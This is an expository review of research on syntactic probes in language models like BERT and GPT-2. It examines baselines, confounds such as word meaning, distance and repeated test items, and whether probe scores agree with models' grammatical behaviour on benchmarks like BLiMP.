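For the original data, the probe's share of the headroom is (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78. On the noisier data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell further, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom did not fall, although the lower score alone could be mistaken for a failure of the representation. The gain from conditional probing nearly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, because it depends, as the raw score does, on how much there is to find.

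A high score can also fall below the floor. Othello-GPT is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and an earlier study used a linear probe to read the colour of each square from its vectors with 74% accuracy. Garg built a floor that records who placed each disc but does not account for discs flipped by later moves, and it was 80% accurate. Because the moves fully determine the board, the ceiling is 100%, and U is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or −0.30. A linear probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move scored 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom.

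Garg did not test syntactic probes, but the formula is easy to apply to them. If the path baseline is the floor and 100% is the ceiling, BERT-large's UUAS of 82.5% recovers (82.5 − 48.9)/(100 − 48.9), or 66%, of the headroom. This figure is rough. The floor should probably be higher, since word positions likely allow better predictions than the path baseline makes, and that would reduce the share, but the share would rise if the ceiling were lowered to reflect that no parser is perfect. Garg recommends reporting a series of floors when no single choice is obvious. For trees, the first floor could use sentence length, and later ones could add the identities of more and more neighbouring words.

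An untrained encoder cannot provide a floor like Garg's, which limits the information available. The encoder's vectors normally determine the whole sentence, so an ideal predictor would score as well from them as from the full input, leaving no room for improvement. The encoder lacks the learned organisation that might make this information easy to extract. The two baselines therefore address different explanations for a probe's score, and a study can report both.

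### Word-order chains and a model trained without speech

In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used the path baseline differently. They trained structural probes on models that learn from recordings alone. Six of the models had learned from 831 hours of spoken Dutch. They tested the probes on 2,406 sentences read by one speaker. For each word, the probe received the average of the model's vectors over the word's duration.

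They compared every tree that the probe produced with two others: the sentence's dependency parse and a chain linking each word to the next. The difference between the two scores has a simple interpretation. A correct edge between neighbours counts towards both, so it cancels out. If b is the number of correct edges between words that are not neighbours, and c is the number of wrong edges between neighbours, then for a sentence of n words:

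score against the parse − score against the chain = (b − c) / (n − 1)

The tree recovered by hand for *The nurse opened a window* was a chain, with each word linked to the next. Its UUAS is 75% against the parse but 100% against the chain, so comparing it with the chain reveals a shortcut that can't be seen from the 75% alone.

By the end of training, all the models trained on speech produced trees closer to the parse than to the chain. De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran the same probe on a model that had the same architecture as two of these six but was trained on 900 hours of sounds other than speech. Its trees were closer to the chain. The reference parses came from software that attaches about 88% of words correctly, so some of the agreement with the parse may reflect how the software parses sentences rather than their actual syntax.

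A model trained on other sounds is a more specific baseline than an untrained one, because it has learned to represent audio well. But it has had no opportunity to learn Dutch words either, so the baseline's low score might reflect poor word recognition rather than missing syntax. The training of one speech model, which the study followed closely, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Most measures of sounds and words overtook the baseline after about 10,000 training steps, but the structural probe's score did so only after about 50,000. The model therefore represented words better than the baseline for much of its training before it represented trees better.

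## Word meaning, distance and tree shape as confounds

A probe may score higher on a trained model than on an untrained encoder because the trained model has learnt about words rather than syntax. To find out which cues probes rely on, researchers have removed or varied one cue at a time in the test sentences and measured the effect on the score.

### Sentences with invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced real words with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The replacement removed cues that come from word meaning, such as the fact that people open windows.

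They started with one-syllable pseudowords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility, and added regular English endings with hand-written rules. This gave them 1,361 word types. They then replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank whenever they had a pseudoword with the same detailed grammatical annotation, such as "plural noun". The correct tree stays the same, and so do function words such as *the* and *of*. Past-tense verbs also stay, because the rules covered only infinitives, present-tense forms and present participles. The nurse sentence might become *The plonth opened a drusk*.

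Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on representations of ordinary sentences from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then tested them on both ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences. They measured the perceptron probe by UUAS and the structural probe by DSpr, because the two probes learn different aspects of the tree.

The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than context-free fastText vectors joined to BERT's position vectors.

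The structural probe's results look worse. Here the best comparison is the majority-tree baseline, which ignores the words and so scores the same on both test sets. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the path baseline's 0.584.

BERT thus lost 53% of its lead in DSpr, but that lead was already small on ordinary sentences, where a method that uses only the sentence's length scored within 0.078 of BERT. DSpr could therefore show little of what BERT's vectors add. The 20.4-point lead in UUAS is better evidence that BERT's vectors help a probe find edges even when many of the words have no meaning.

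### Missing meaning or unfamiliar input?

The scores could also have fallen because the invented words never appeared in the language models' training data. The models' vectors for such words may be poor in every respect, including syntax. In that case, the fall would show that the models process unfamiliar input badly, and the probes might have made little use of meaning in ordinary sentences.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector of a split word's first piece, which may have added to the problem. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, that vector cannot reflect a plural or verb ending in a later piece. This might help explain why GPT-2 did worst, but not why RoBERTa's lead shrank more than BERT's.

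A test with real words avoids some of these difficulties. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced content words with others from the same treebank. Each replacement had to have occurred elsewhere with the same part of speech, relation to its head and relations to its dependents. For example, they replaced a verb that had a subject and an object with another verb that had occurred with both. Language-specific rules corrected details such as the choice between *a* and *an*. The resulting sentences are mostly grammatical but make little sense.

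Arps and colleagues built such treebanks for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and used them to test the labelled, directed probe from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues. The probe's scores fell for both masked models (such as BERT) and left-to-right models, but it kept most of its accuracy. The drop was larger for left-to-right models, and larger for attaching words to heads than for naming relations. That last difference would make sense if the probe used meaning mainly for attachment.

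The replacement words were real, so unfamiliar words cannot explain this fall, and some of the Jabberwocky result probably does reflect a loss of meaning. The sentences are still unusual, though, and in a small evaluation native speakers judged only 73% to 87% of them grammatical, depending on the language. Real words in senseless combinations may also mislead a probe in a way that pseudowords would not. For example, if a verb's usual object appears elsewhere in the sentence, the probe may wrongly predict an edge between the two.

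Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about whether BERT encodes syntax. They note that the fall in accuracy may reflect a weakness of the probes, which were trained on sentences where meaning was a useful cue and where nothing discouraged relying on it. A probe trained on Jabberwocky sentences might find syntactic information that theirs missed, but they did not have enough pseudowords to train one. They conclude that existing probes do not isolate syntax, so a high score on ordinary sentences should not count as evidence about syntax alone.

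### From 125 trees to a billion

Even a nearly perfect score on Jabberwocky sentences would not satisfy Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, because the probes predict only undirected, unlabelled trees. Their count for a sentence of five words shows how much this simplifies the task:

- The formula n^(n−2) gives 5³, or 125, undirected trees.
- Choosing a root fixes the direction of every edge. With five possible roots, there are 5 × 125, or 625, directed trees.
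- Each of the four edges can have any of 36 labels. This multiplies the number by 36⁴, or 1,679,616, to give 1,049,760,000.

A five-word sentence has 125 possible undirected trees, but only 55 of them have no crossing edges when drawn above the sentence. English trees seldom have crossing edges, so the effective choice is mostly among those 55.

The figure of a billion, on the other hand, overstates the difficulty of predicting labelled trees, because nearly all of the increase comes from the labels, and many labels are easy to guess. *The* and *a* in the nurse sentence are almost certainly determiners, for example, and Pimentel and colleagues labelled most English edges correctly with a lookup table. Labels and directions still make the test stricter, because the probe must distinguish subjects from objects and heads from dependents, but labelled scores should also be compared with a baseline.

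### Distance, depth and intervening nouns

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested how much the probes depend on distance. The researchers trained the structural probe and a variant, the Polar Probe, on the English Web Treebank. The Polar Probe also predicts the direction and type of each edge from the angle between vectors. They then tested both probes on treebank sentences and on 80,000 sentences generated from templates that vary the relation between a subject and its verb.

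| Template | Example | What changes as the sentence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers | *The mouse quickly and silently moves* | Distance between subject and verb |
| Prepositional phrase | *The mouse by the cat moves* | Distance and the number of intervening nouns |
| Centre embedding | *The mouse that the cat chases moves* | Distance for the outer pair, depth for the inner pair |
| Right branching | *The cat believes that the mouse moves* | Depth, with distance constant |

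In the sentences with fillers, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 percentage points. The adverbs add no competing noun, so interference from another possible subject cannot explain the drop. Accuracy on the treebank also fell as distance increased and as the head was deeper below the root.

Deep edges in ordinary text may also be long, so the researchers used the templates to separate depth from distance. In right-branching sentences, where distance stays the same, accuracy fell with depth but recovered somewhat at the end of the sentence. In centre-embedded sentences, the deepest subject and verb are adjacent and the outermost pair is farthest apart. The probes did better on the deeper pairs, so distance mattered more than depth.

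Nouns between the subject and the verb caused further errors. In a sentence such as *The mouse by the cat moves*, the Polar Probe tends to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*. The predicted tree has a fixed number of edges, so each wrong edge replaces a correct one, often the edge between the preposition and its noun. Errors were more common when the intervening noun had the same grammatical number as the subject, so *cats*, which does not agree with *moves*, would interfere less than *cat*. The probe therefore seems to use grammatical number as well as distance. It also made more errors when the verb had the wrong form, as in *The mouse by the cat move*.

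Despite these failures, the trained probes found edges far better than a baseline that used distances between the model's raw activations, with no trained matrix. They also beat a baseline that relied on word order. Training the matrix helps a great deal, but the raw baseline is not trained on a treebank, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead comes from what the model encodes and how much from what the probe learns. Raw activations also did as well as the probes on the easiest cases, adjacent subjects and verbs in centre-embedded sentences, and about as well on the hardest, treebank edges whose head was ten levels deep.

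These errors may come from the probe, so they do not show that the models fail to represent long-range syntax. Most of the edges in the probe's training data connect adjacent words, which may bias it towards short links. The study also suggests that a linear probe may distort syntax if the model encodes it nonlinearly, though some errors may come from the language models themselves. Training a probe on a balanced set of distances would help to distinguish these explanations.

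### Differences between grammatical relations

Distance affects some relations more than others. Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the share of correct edges for each relation in the Penn Treebank. In all five of their models, accuracy averaged over relations fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For negation and auxiliary verbs, the fall was almost perfectly linear in the logarithm of distance. A linear fit was poor for some other relations, such as clauses that serve as objects.

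The frequency of a relation did not determine how well the probe recovered it. Adverbial clauses, as in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*, are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries, but the probe recovered the auxiliaries far more often.

Vigneaux and colleagues found that accuracy also depends on the diversity of a relation's heads, largely independently of distance, and is lower when the heads are very varied. They measured diversity with a form of entropy that gives less weight to differences between words with similar embeddings. They conjecture that the model's attention heads connect a dependent to its syntactic head less easily when possible heads lie in many directions in the vector space. If so, the representation is less abstract than a grammar, in which an edge is the same relation whatever words it connects. The result could also reflect a limitation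 of the probe, since a single linear map may fit a narrow class of heads more easily than a broad one.

None of the main patterns appeared when the analysis was repeated on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order. Such a model can learn which words occur in the same sentences but has little opportunity to learn English word order, so the result is evidence that co-occurrence alone does not produce the patterns.

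### Why word predictability made no difference

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also measured the effect of surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the preceding words. On treebank sentences, probe accuracy hardly changed with the surprisal of the head or the dependent. On the template sentences, it rose slightly with the head's surprisal and fell slightly with the dependent's. The paper suggests that probes should therefore generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deeply nested ones.

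This is compatible with the Jabberwocky result because the two experiments vary different things. The last word of *The nurse opened a parasol* is surprising, but it is a plausible object of *opened*, so a probe that relied on meaning could still link the two. In a Jabberwocky sentence, the invented noun has no meaning for the probe to match with the verb. Surprisal also depends on all the preceding words, whereas a probe that relied on meaning would use how well a particular head and dependent fit together.

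The null result is good evidence that the probes' accuracy does not depend on words being predictable. It does not show that they would stay accurate on sentences that make no sense, because nearly all the treebank sentences make sense. Probes have scored lower when researchers tested them on nonsense. Both results could be right. A study that varied the fit between head and dependent while holding surprisal constant would test this more directly.

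### Items that recur in the training data

A probe can also score higher when test sentences repeat material from its training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for this repetition in 17 edge-probing datasets. In an edge-probing task, a classifier receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as a part of speech or the relation between two words.

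Most of the test items also occur in the training data with only one label, so a classifier could answer by memorising them. These items made up 97% of the test set for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, 62% for naming the relation between two words, and 68% for deciding whether an edge connects two words.

They then removed these items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. The table gives percentage accuracies on Penn Treebank tasks for a probe with one hidden layer. The figures for the full test sets were calculated from the filtered accuracies and the relative falls that the paper reports.

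| Task | Full test: BERT | Full test: random | Filtered: BERT | Filtered: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Naming the relation | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Deciding whether an edge exists | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

Filtering widened the gap between BERT and the random encoder from 14 to 35 points for tagging and from 28 to 43 for naming relations. Ray Choudhury and Kalra infer that the small gaps in earlier work came largely from biased test data and that simple probes can reveal the difference without measures such as codelength.

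However, the filter keeps only items on which exact memorisation fails, so an encoder that does little more than help the probe memorise words will do badly. Many of the remaining items are words or pairs that never occurred in the probe's training data. BERT's trained embeddings place new words near similar familiar ones, whereas the random copy has no such embeddings. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from what BERT has learnt about individual words.

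On the third task, which is the closest to recovering a tree, the gap narrowed from 7.8 to 6.7 points. With a linear probe, BERT's lead on the filtered data was only 1.3 points, and random RoBERTa slightly outperformed trained RoBERTa.

The form of the probe probably explains much of this. Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the two words' vectors before giving them to the classifier. A linear probe with weights w then calculates w·(hᵢ + hⱼ)/2, which is the sum of a separate score for each word. It can learn that some words often occur in connected pairs, but it cannot compare the two words to see whether they belong together. A structural probe can, because it measures the difference between their vectors. The small gap for edges is therefore weak evidence about what BERT encodes, and the wider gaps on the other tasks do not show that filtering would restore the gap for whole trees.

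### Frequent word pairs

Associations between particular words can also look like syntax. If *opened* and *window* often occur together, a model may associate them whether or not one depends on the other. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in attention heads.

One of their methods takes a headword and checks whether its dependent is among the three words with the highest attention scores. Another masks the headword and checks which words' attention changes most. They used these methods to rank all 144 attention heads in each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base for subjects, objects, two kinds of modifier and coreference.

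They then added two controls:

- **Word substitution** changes one of the two words into a different form, such as *introduced* into *introduction*, so that the sentence becomes ungrammatical.
- **Label matching** pairs the headword with an unrelated word and labels the pair as if the relation held.

An attention head that scores highly on either control moves down the ranking, because it may be responding to familiar pairs instead of syntax. For the five top-ranked heads in BERT under the attention-score method, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the target word was among the top three.

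| Test pairs | Ranking without controls | Ranking with both controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs in ordinary sentences | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Correct pairs that rarely occur together | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Pairs after word substitution | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| Unrelated pairs | 18.2 | 10.2 |

The improvement on rare pairs is the most convincing result, because the ranking did not use these pairs. Ma and colleagues created them by replacing the dependent with a word of the same part of speech that occurs fewer than five times with the headword in English Wikipedia. Across all their methods, the controls raised accuracy on rare pairs by an average of 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. The controls also made the rankings more stable when the researchers varied sentence length, the number of clauses and the distance between the words.

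The fall on substituted words is harder to interpret. A reader of *Members introduction legislation* can still tell which word should be the verb and what its subject is. An attention head that links *members* to *introduction* may be handling a grammatical error correctly, so penalising it could remove a head that does track syntax.

The rarity of a word pair is also closer than surprisal to what the Jabberwocky test varies, because it concerns the association between a head and its dependent. Without controls, the attention-score method did worse on rare pairs than on ordinary ones (by 12.6 points for BERT), while the masking method did 2.7 points better. So whether a weak association lowers the score depends on the probing method. Ma and colleagues caution that their controls may not work for other kinds of probe, and they did not test probes trained on word vectors.

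### Sentences whose dependency parse stays constant

The experiments so far remove or vary a cue that might inflate the score. Kennedy, in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, instead looked for structure that an ordinary score would miss. The test sentences are questions like those in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. In all of them, *what* is one edge from the final verb in the dependency tree, but their structures differ in Minimalism, a theory associated with Noam Chomsky that builds sentences from nested phrases, some of which contain positions with no spoken word.

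| Question | Dependency distance, *what* to final verb | Approximate distance in the Minimalist tree |
|---|---|---|
| *What did she see him eat?* | 1 | 11 |
| *What did she expect him to eat?* | 1 | 13 |
| *What did she think he ate?* | 1 | 15 |

Kennedy fed 18,252 such questions, some with two levels of embedding, to the probe that Hewitt and Manning had trained on layer 16 of BERT-large. If the probe responded only to dependency structure, its predicted distances should be the same for every type. Kennedy analyzed only the 4,034 questions (22%) in which the probe correctly linked *what* to the verb.

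The predicted distances differed between question types, and a regression that allowed for the number of words between *what* and the verb found that the differences grew with that number. Kennedy concludes that BERT's vectors reflect something like the Minimalist hierarchy. The regression supports this more strongly for *think* questions than for *expect* questions. It puts *what* and the verb 0.12 farther apart in *think* questions than in *see* questions at a distance of five words, and 0.26 farther apart at ten. For *expect* questions, the difference from *see* questions is −0.05 at five words and +0.07 at ten, so the predicted order of these two types holds only at longer distances. (These figures combine the reported coefficients and assume that distance enters as a plain word count.)

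A simpler explanation for the clearer difference may be that *think* introduces a finite clause, with a verb that shows tense, and the other two verbs do not. Kennedy acknowledges this possibility but argues that the difference between *see* and *expect* counts against it, since both take clauses without tense. That difference is small and changes direction, so it is weak evidence against the simpler explanation. Selecting only correctly linked questions may also have distorted the comparison, because the probe tends to link words that it places close together and its success rate varied between types.

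Whatever the explanation, every question in the analysis would get the same UUAS. The predicted distances differ in consistent ways that UUAS doesn't measure, and some of these differences may reflect real structure.

### Inflated scores and hidden structure

Most of these confounds can both raise a score and conceal something that the model encodes.

| Confound | How it can inflate the score | How it can hide structure |
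|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | The probe links words that fit together in sense | The probe learns to rely on meaning and neglects syntactic information |
| Distance | Easy links between neighbours make up much of the score | The probe learns a preference for short links and misses long ones |
| Tree shape | Common shapes allow good guesses | None evident |
| Repeated items | The probe recalls labels from training | High scores for random encoders conceal the benefit of language-model training |
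| Frequent word pairs | An association passes for a grammatical relation | Noise in the rankings conceals attention heads that track syntax |
| Annotation scheme | None in Kennedy's test | The score ignores or penalises distinctions that the scheme leaves out |

The proportion of adjacent-word edges in a test set can affect a probe's score more than a real difference between models does. Suppose a probe recovers 90% of edges between adjacent words and 60% of longer ones. If half the edges are adjacent, roughly as in the Penn Treebank, its UUAS is 75%. On a corpus where 70% are adjacent, the same probe scores 81%. If another model's vectors allowed the probe to recover 70% of longer edges, the score on the first corpus would rise only to 80%. Researchers can distinguish a better model from an easier corpus by reporting accuracy separately for each distance and relation.

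## Whether probe scores agree with model behaviour

Baselines and altered test sentences help show where a probe's accuracy comes from, but neither uses the language model's own predictions, which provide an external check. If a syntactic probe measures how much grammatical information a model encodes, models with higher probe scores should also be better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

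Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of English sentences that differ in one small respect, such as *The cats licked themselves* and *The cats licked itself*. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which the researchers group into 13 areas of grammar.

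### No clear relation across models

For each model, Agarwal and colleagues applied three probes to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair: the structural probe, its orthogonal variant and the probe that picks each word's head. All three had been trained on an automatic parser's trees, including the parser's mistakes.

They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

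Even a clearly positive slope β₁ would be hard to interpret. A larger model trained on more text may have vectors that encode everything better, including word meaning, and may also predict words better. Its probe score and BLiMP accuracy would then both be high, whether or not its predictions depended on syntax trees.

To allow for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe on a task that has little to do with syntax. The probe takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors learnt from co-occurrence. This task measures the quality of the model's vectors, whereas a control task with random labels measures the probe's ability to memorise. The table shows how well each probe predicted overall BLiMP accuracy.

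| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control (for the structural probe's layers) | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher tends to be 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. None of the slopes is significant, and the structural probe predicts behaviour hardly better than its control. When the regression included both, the structural probe's slope fell to 0.109.

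Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each area of grammar and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The syntax probes' only significant result was for anaphor agreement, which includes the *themselves* example. The structural probe had an adjusted R² of 0.27 and the orthogonal probe 0.36, but the head-word probe's was close to zero. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and including it barely changed the structural probe's slope. Better vectors in general, at least as measured by this control, therefore don't explain the result.

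The control probe significantly predicted accuracy in a different area, irregular verb forms such as *broke* and *broken*, with an adjusted R² of 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues argue that if a non-syntactic probe can predict accuracy in one area of grammar, a syntax probe's success in one area is poor evidence that syntax is responsible. The warning is reasonable, but the control may be relevant to irregular forms, because knowing them largely means knowing individual words.

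### What 32 models can rule out

Agarwal and colleagues provide good evidence against a very close relation between probe scores and performance on targeted tests of grammar, but they can't exclude a moderate one. Their conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" this performance is stronger than their data support. The structural probe's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 with overall BLiMP accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.57 for 32 models. For a single area of grammar, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to remain significant after the strictest step of the correction. Even these figures assume that the models are independent, but the 32 include four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and five Llama models.

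The signs of the slopes are stronger evidence for their view than the p-values. The structural probe's slope was positive in seven of the 13 areas and negative in six. It was slightly negative for subject–verb agreement and for filler-gap dependencies, which connect a word such as *what* to a verb later in the sentence. Both depend on links that a dependency tree records, so a weak but general relation between trees and behaviour should have appeared there.

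Differences between types of model might also hide a relation between UUAS and the behavioural scores. In the 21 left-to-right models, a word's vector cannot reflect later words, which may lower UUAS without making the model worse at grammar. The researchers also computed the behavioural scores differently for the two types. For left-to-right models, they added up the log-probability of each token given the preceding ones. For the other 11, they used a score based on predicting each token from the words on both sides. Three of these 11 are ELECTRA discriminators, which are trained to detect replaced words rather than to predict missing ones, so their probabilities may be a poor measure of their grammatical ability. Repeating the regressions on the left-to-right models alone would avoid these problems, though with fewer models it would detect only stronger correlations.

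### Edges and choices in the same sentence

Agarwal and colleagues also compared each model's probe results with its own behaviour. For four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs, they identified a critical edge that seemed relevant to choosing the grammatical sentence. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, where the ungrammatical version has *aggravates*, the critical edge connects *prints* and *aggravate*. They counted a match when the structural probe found the edge and the model chose the right sentence, or when both failed. In three of the four sets, most models had a match rate between 40% and 60%.

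This match rate looks like chance, but it also depends on how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose the probe finds the edge in 60 of 100 sentences and the model makes the right choice in 90. If the two are unrelated, the expected match rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. If they are as closely related as possible, both succeed on 60 sentences and both fail on 10, so the match rate is 70%. A correlation within each set would be more informative than the match rate.

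Some of the mismatches may also come from the probe, because an intervening noun such as *vase* often makes structural probes miss the edge even when the model gets the agreement right.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs that a model judged correctly with the UUAS of sentences from pairs it misjudged. Only 8 of the 67 sets had a significantly higher mean UUAS for correctly judged pairs in at least five models. However, each set comes from a template, so its sentences have similar trees, and their UUAS may vary too little to predict the models' judgements.

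### The same 48 sentences measured in three ways

A closer comparison would give the probe and the model the same sentences and the same choice. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, designed one around the understood subject of a verb. In *John told Mary to leave*, the understood subject of *leave* is Mary, but in *John promised Mary to leave*, it is John. Linguists call the first pattern object control and the second subject control. Picking the noun nearest to *to leave* gives the right answer for *told* and the wrong one for *promised*.

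The test has 48 sentences, with eight of each pattern in English, Chinese and German. Lu and colleagues made three measurements on seven models, each a choice between the two nouns:

- **Behaviour.** The model receives the sentence with a question such as "Who is understood to leave early?", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers. Another format asks the model to choose between two paraphrases.
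- **Output-layer readout.** The researchers take the matrix that normally turns the model's final vectors into word predictions, apply it to the vectors of each layer, and compare the scores of the two nouns.
- **Probe.** A linear classifier receives the vectors of one or both nouns, the embedded verb, or a combination, and predicts which noun is correct.

Averaged over all the sentences, the probe scored at least as high as the readout, which scored at least as high as behaviour. The largest gap was on subject control in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions. It answered the question correctly 25.0% of the time, while the probe was right 90.3% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the representation contains the information and that the gap arises at the output.

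The design partly produces this ordering, because the probe's score is the best from any layer and any of five combinations of inputs, and the behaviour score has no similar advantage. The largest model has 40 layers, so its probe score is the best of 200. If 200 probes guessed independently on 48 sentences, the best would probably get about 70% right. Probes on neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but it could account for the weakest models' best scores of 60% to 67%.

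Selection alone is unlikely to explain 90.3%, but that figure comes from a small sample. The 24 subject-control sentences are eight situations translated into three languages, and a score of 25.0% means six correct answers. When a probe trains on all three languages, the translations of a held-out sentence remain in the training data.

The probe's task is also easier than it appears, because the right answer is the first noun in every subject-control sentence and the second in every object-control sentence. The probe only needs to distinguish verbs like *promise* from verbs like *tell*, which it could do by memorising them, especially as all eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb. To check this, Lu and colleagues trained the probe without any of the sentences that had a given main verb, then tested it on those sentences. They also repeated the behavioural test on the Qwen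 models with the answer options in both orders. The table gives percentage accuracies on the subject-control sentences.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: question | 25 | 79 |
| Behaviour: paraphrase | 50 | 58 |
| Behaviour: choice of answer, both orders averaged | 50 | 94 |
| Behaviour: choice of label, both orders averaged | 65 | 96 |
| Probe, one sentence held out | 90 | 99 |
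| Probe, one verb held out | 47 | 97 |

When the tested verbs are held out of the training data, the accuracy of the small model's probe falls from 90% to 47%, about the level of guessing. The probe behind the largest gap in the study therefore seems to have recognised particular verbs, a problem that Lu and colleagues acknowledge affects all six smaller models. However, holding out a subject-control verb leaves mostly object-control sentences in the training data, which biases the probe towards the wrong noun. On one Llama model, accuracy fell to 25%, well below chance. The small model may therefore still have the information, but there is little evidence that it does.

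The larger model's probe passes the check, but the behavioural test is a problem. Lu and colleagues emphasise the 42-point gap between the probe's perfect accuracy and the model's 58% in the paraphrase format. When results were averaged over both orders of the answer options, the model answered 94% or 96% correctly, which removes most of the gap. They rule out option order as an explanation by citing the small model's results, but those results don't rule it out for the larger model. Another scoring method, without averaging over orders, gave the larger model 50%, so its measured accuracy on the same sentences ranged from 50% to 96%.

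For the small model, the held-out-verb probe scores 47% and the order-balanced answers score 50% or 65%. For the large model, the probe scores 97% and the answers score 94% or 96%. Two models and 24 sentences are too few to establish that probes and behaviour agree, but these figures are a poor basis for claiming a large disagreement.

### Probes that predict grammaticality

Two other studies from 2026 used probes to predict whether a whole sentence is grammatical. These probes do not recover trees, but researchers can test them and the model's probabilities on the same BLiMP pairs. A probe gets a pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher.

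Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes on ordinary sentences and copies they had corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Across six models, the probes chose the grammatical sentence in roughly 80% to 88% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for the models' length-adjusted probabilities. The probes' lead was about 13 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B but only about one point for OLMo-3-7B.

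Probabilities were more accurate than the probes on Dutch pairs in all four models tested, and on anaphor agreement in all six, where they were right 98% or 99% of the time. Three of those six models are among the 32 that Agarwal and colleagues tested. If good models are all close to 100% on anaphor agreement, the one significant correlation they found probably depends on a few weaker models.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, gave their probe less opportunity to learn. They subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones to get a vector θ. The probe calls a sentence grammatical if θᵀx is positive, where x is the sentence's centred vector. Across 25 models, the probe's accuracy on BLiMP pairs ranged from 13.4 points below that of the model's probabilities to 6.9 points above. The probe compared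 more favourably in larger models. It was more accurate than the probabilities in nearly every model on some sets of pairs, and less accurate in nearly every model on others.

A probe can score higher than a model's probabilities without the model encoding more grammar than its predictions show. Wang and colleagues trained their probe on tens of thousands of labelled sentences but took the probabilities from the model with no further training, so some of the probe's lead may come from the labels. The less consistent results of Li and Kim's simpler probe fit this explanation, but Li and Kim also used only the last layer, while Wang and colleagues chose the best layer for each model.

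Probe scores and sentence probabilities appear to capture different things. Li and Kim trained some probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Wang and colleagues report correlations of only 0.23 to 0.31 between probe scores and probabilities on BLiMP, but this is weaker evidence. A sentence's probability depends heavily on how common its words are, so both measures could be higher for the grammatical sentence in every pair and still correlate weakly across sentences.

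### Information that a model does not use

A probe may also disagree with behaviour because the model does not use what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* demonstrates this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe then had to distinguish past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same type of network had trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

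Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. On the full training data, the same type of network reached 82.5% with pretrained vectors and 61.4% with random ones. The probe therefore measured information from the vectors' earlier training task as well as what the network learnt from its own task.

The result applies less directly to a language model, because almost any grammatical property helps predict some words. But a property can help with some predictions and not others, and a probe score does not distinguish these cases. Lu and colleagues credit Lasri and colleagues (2022) with making this distinction explicit for grammatical number.

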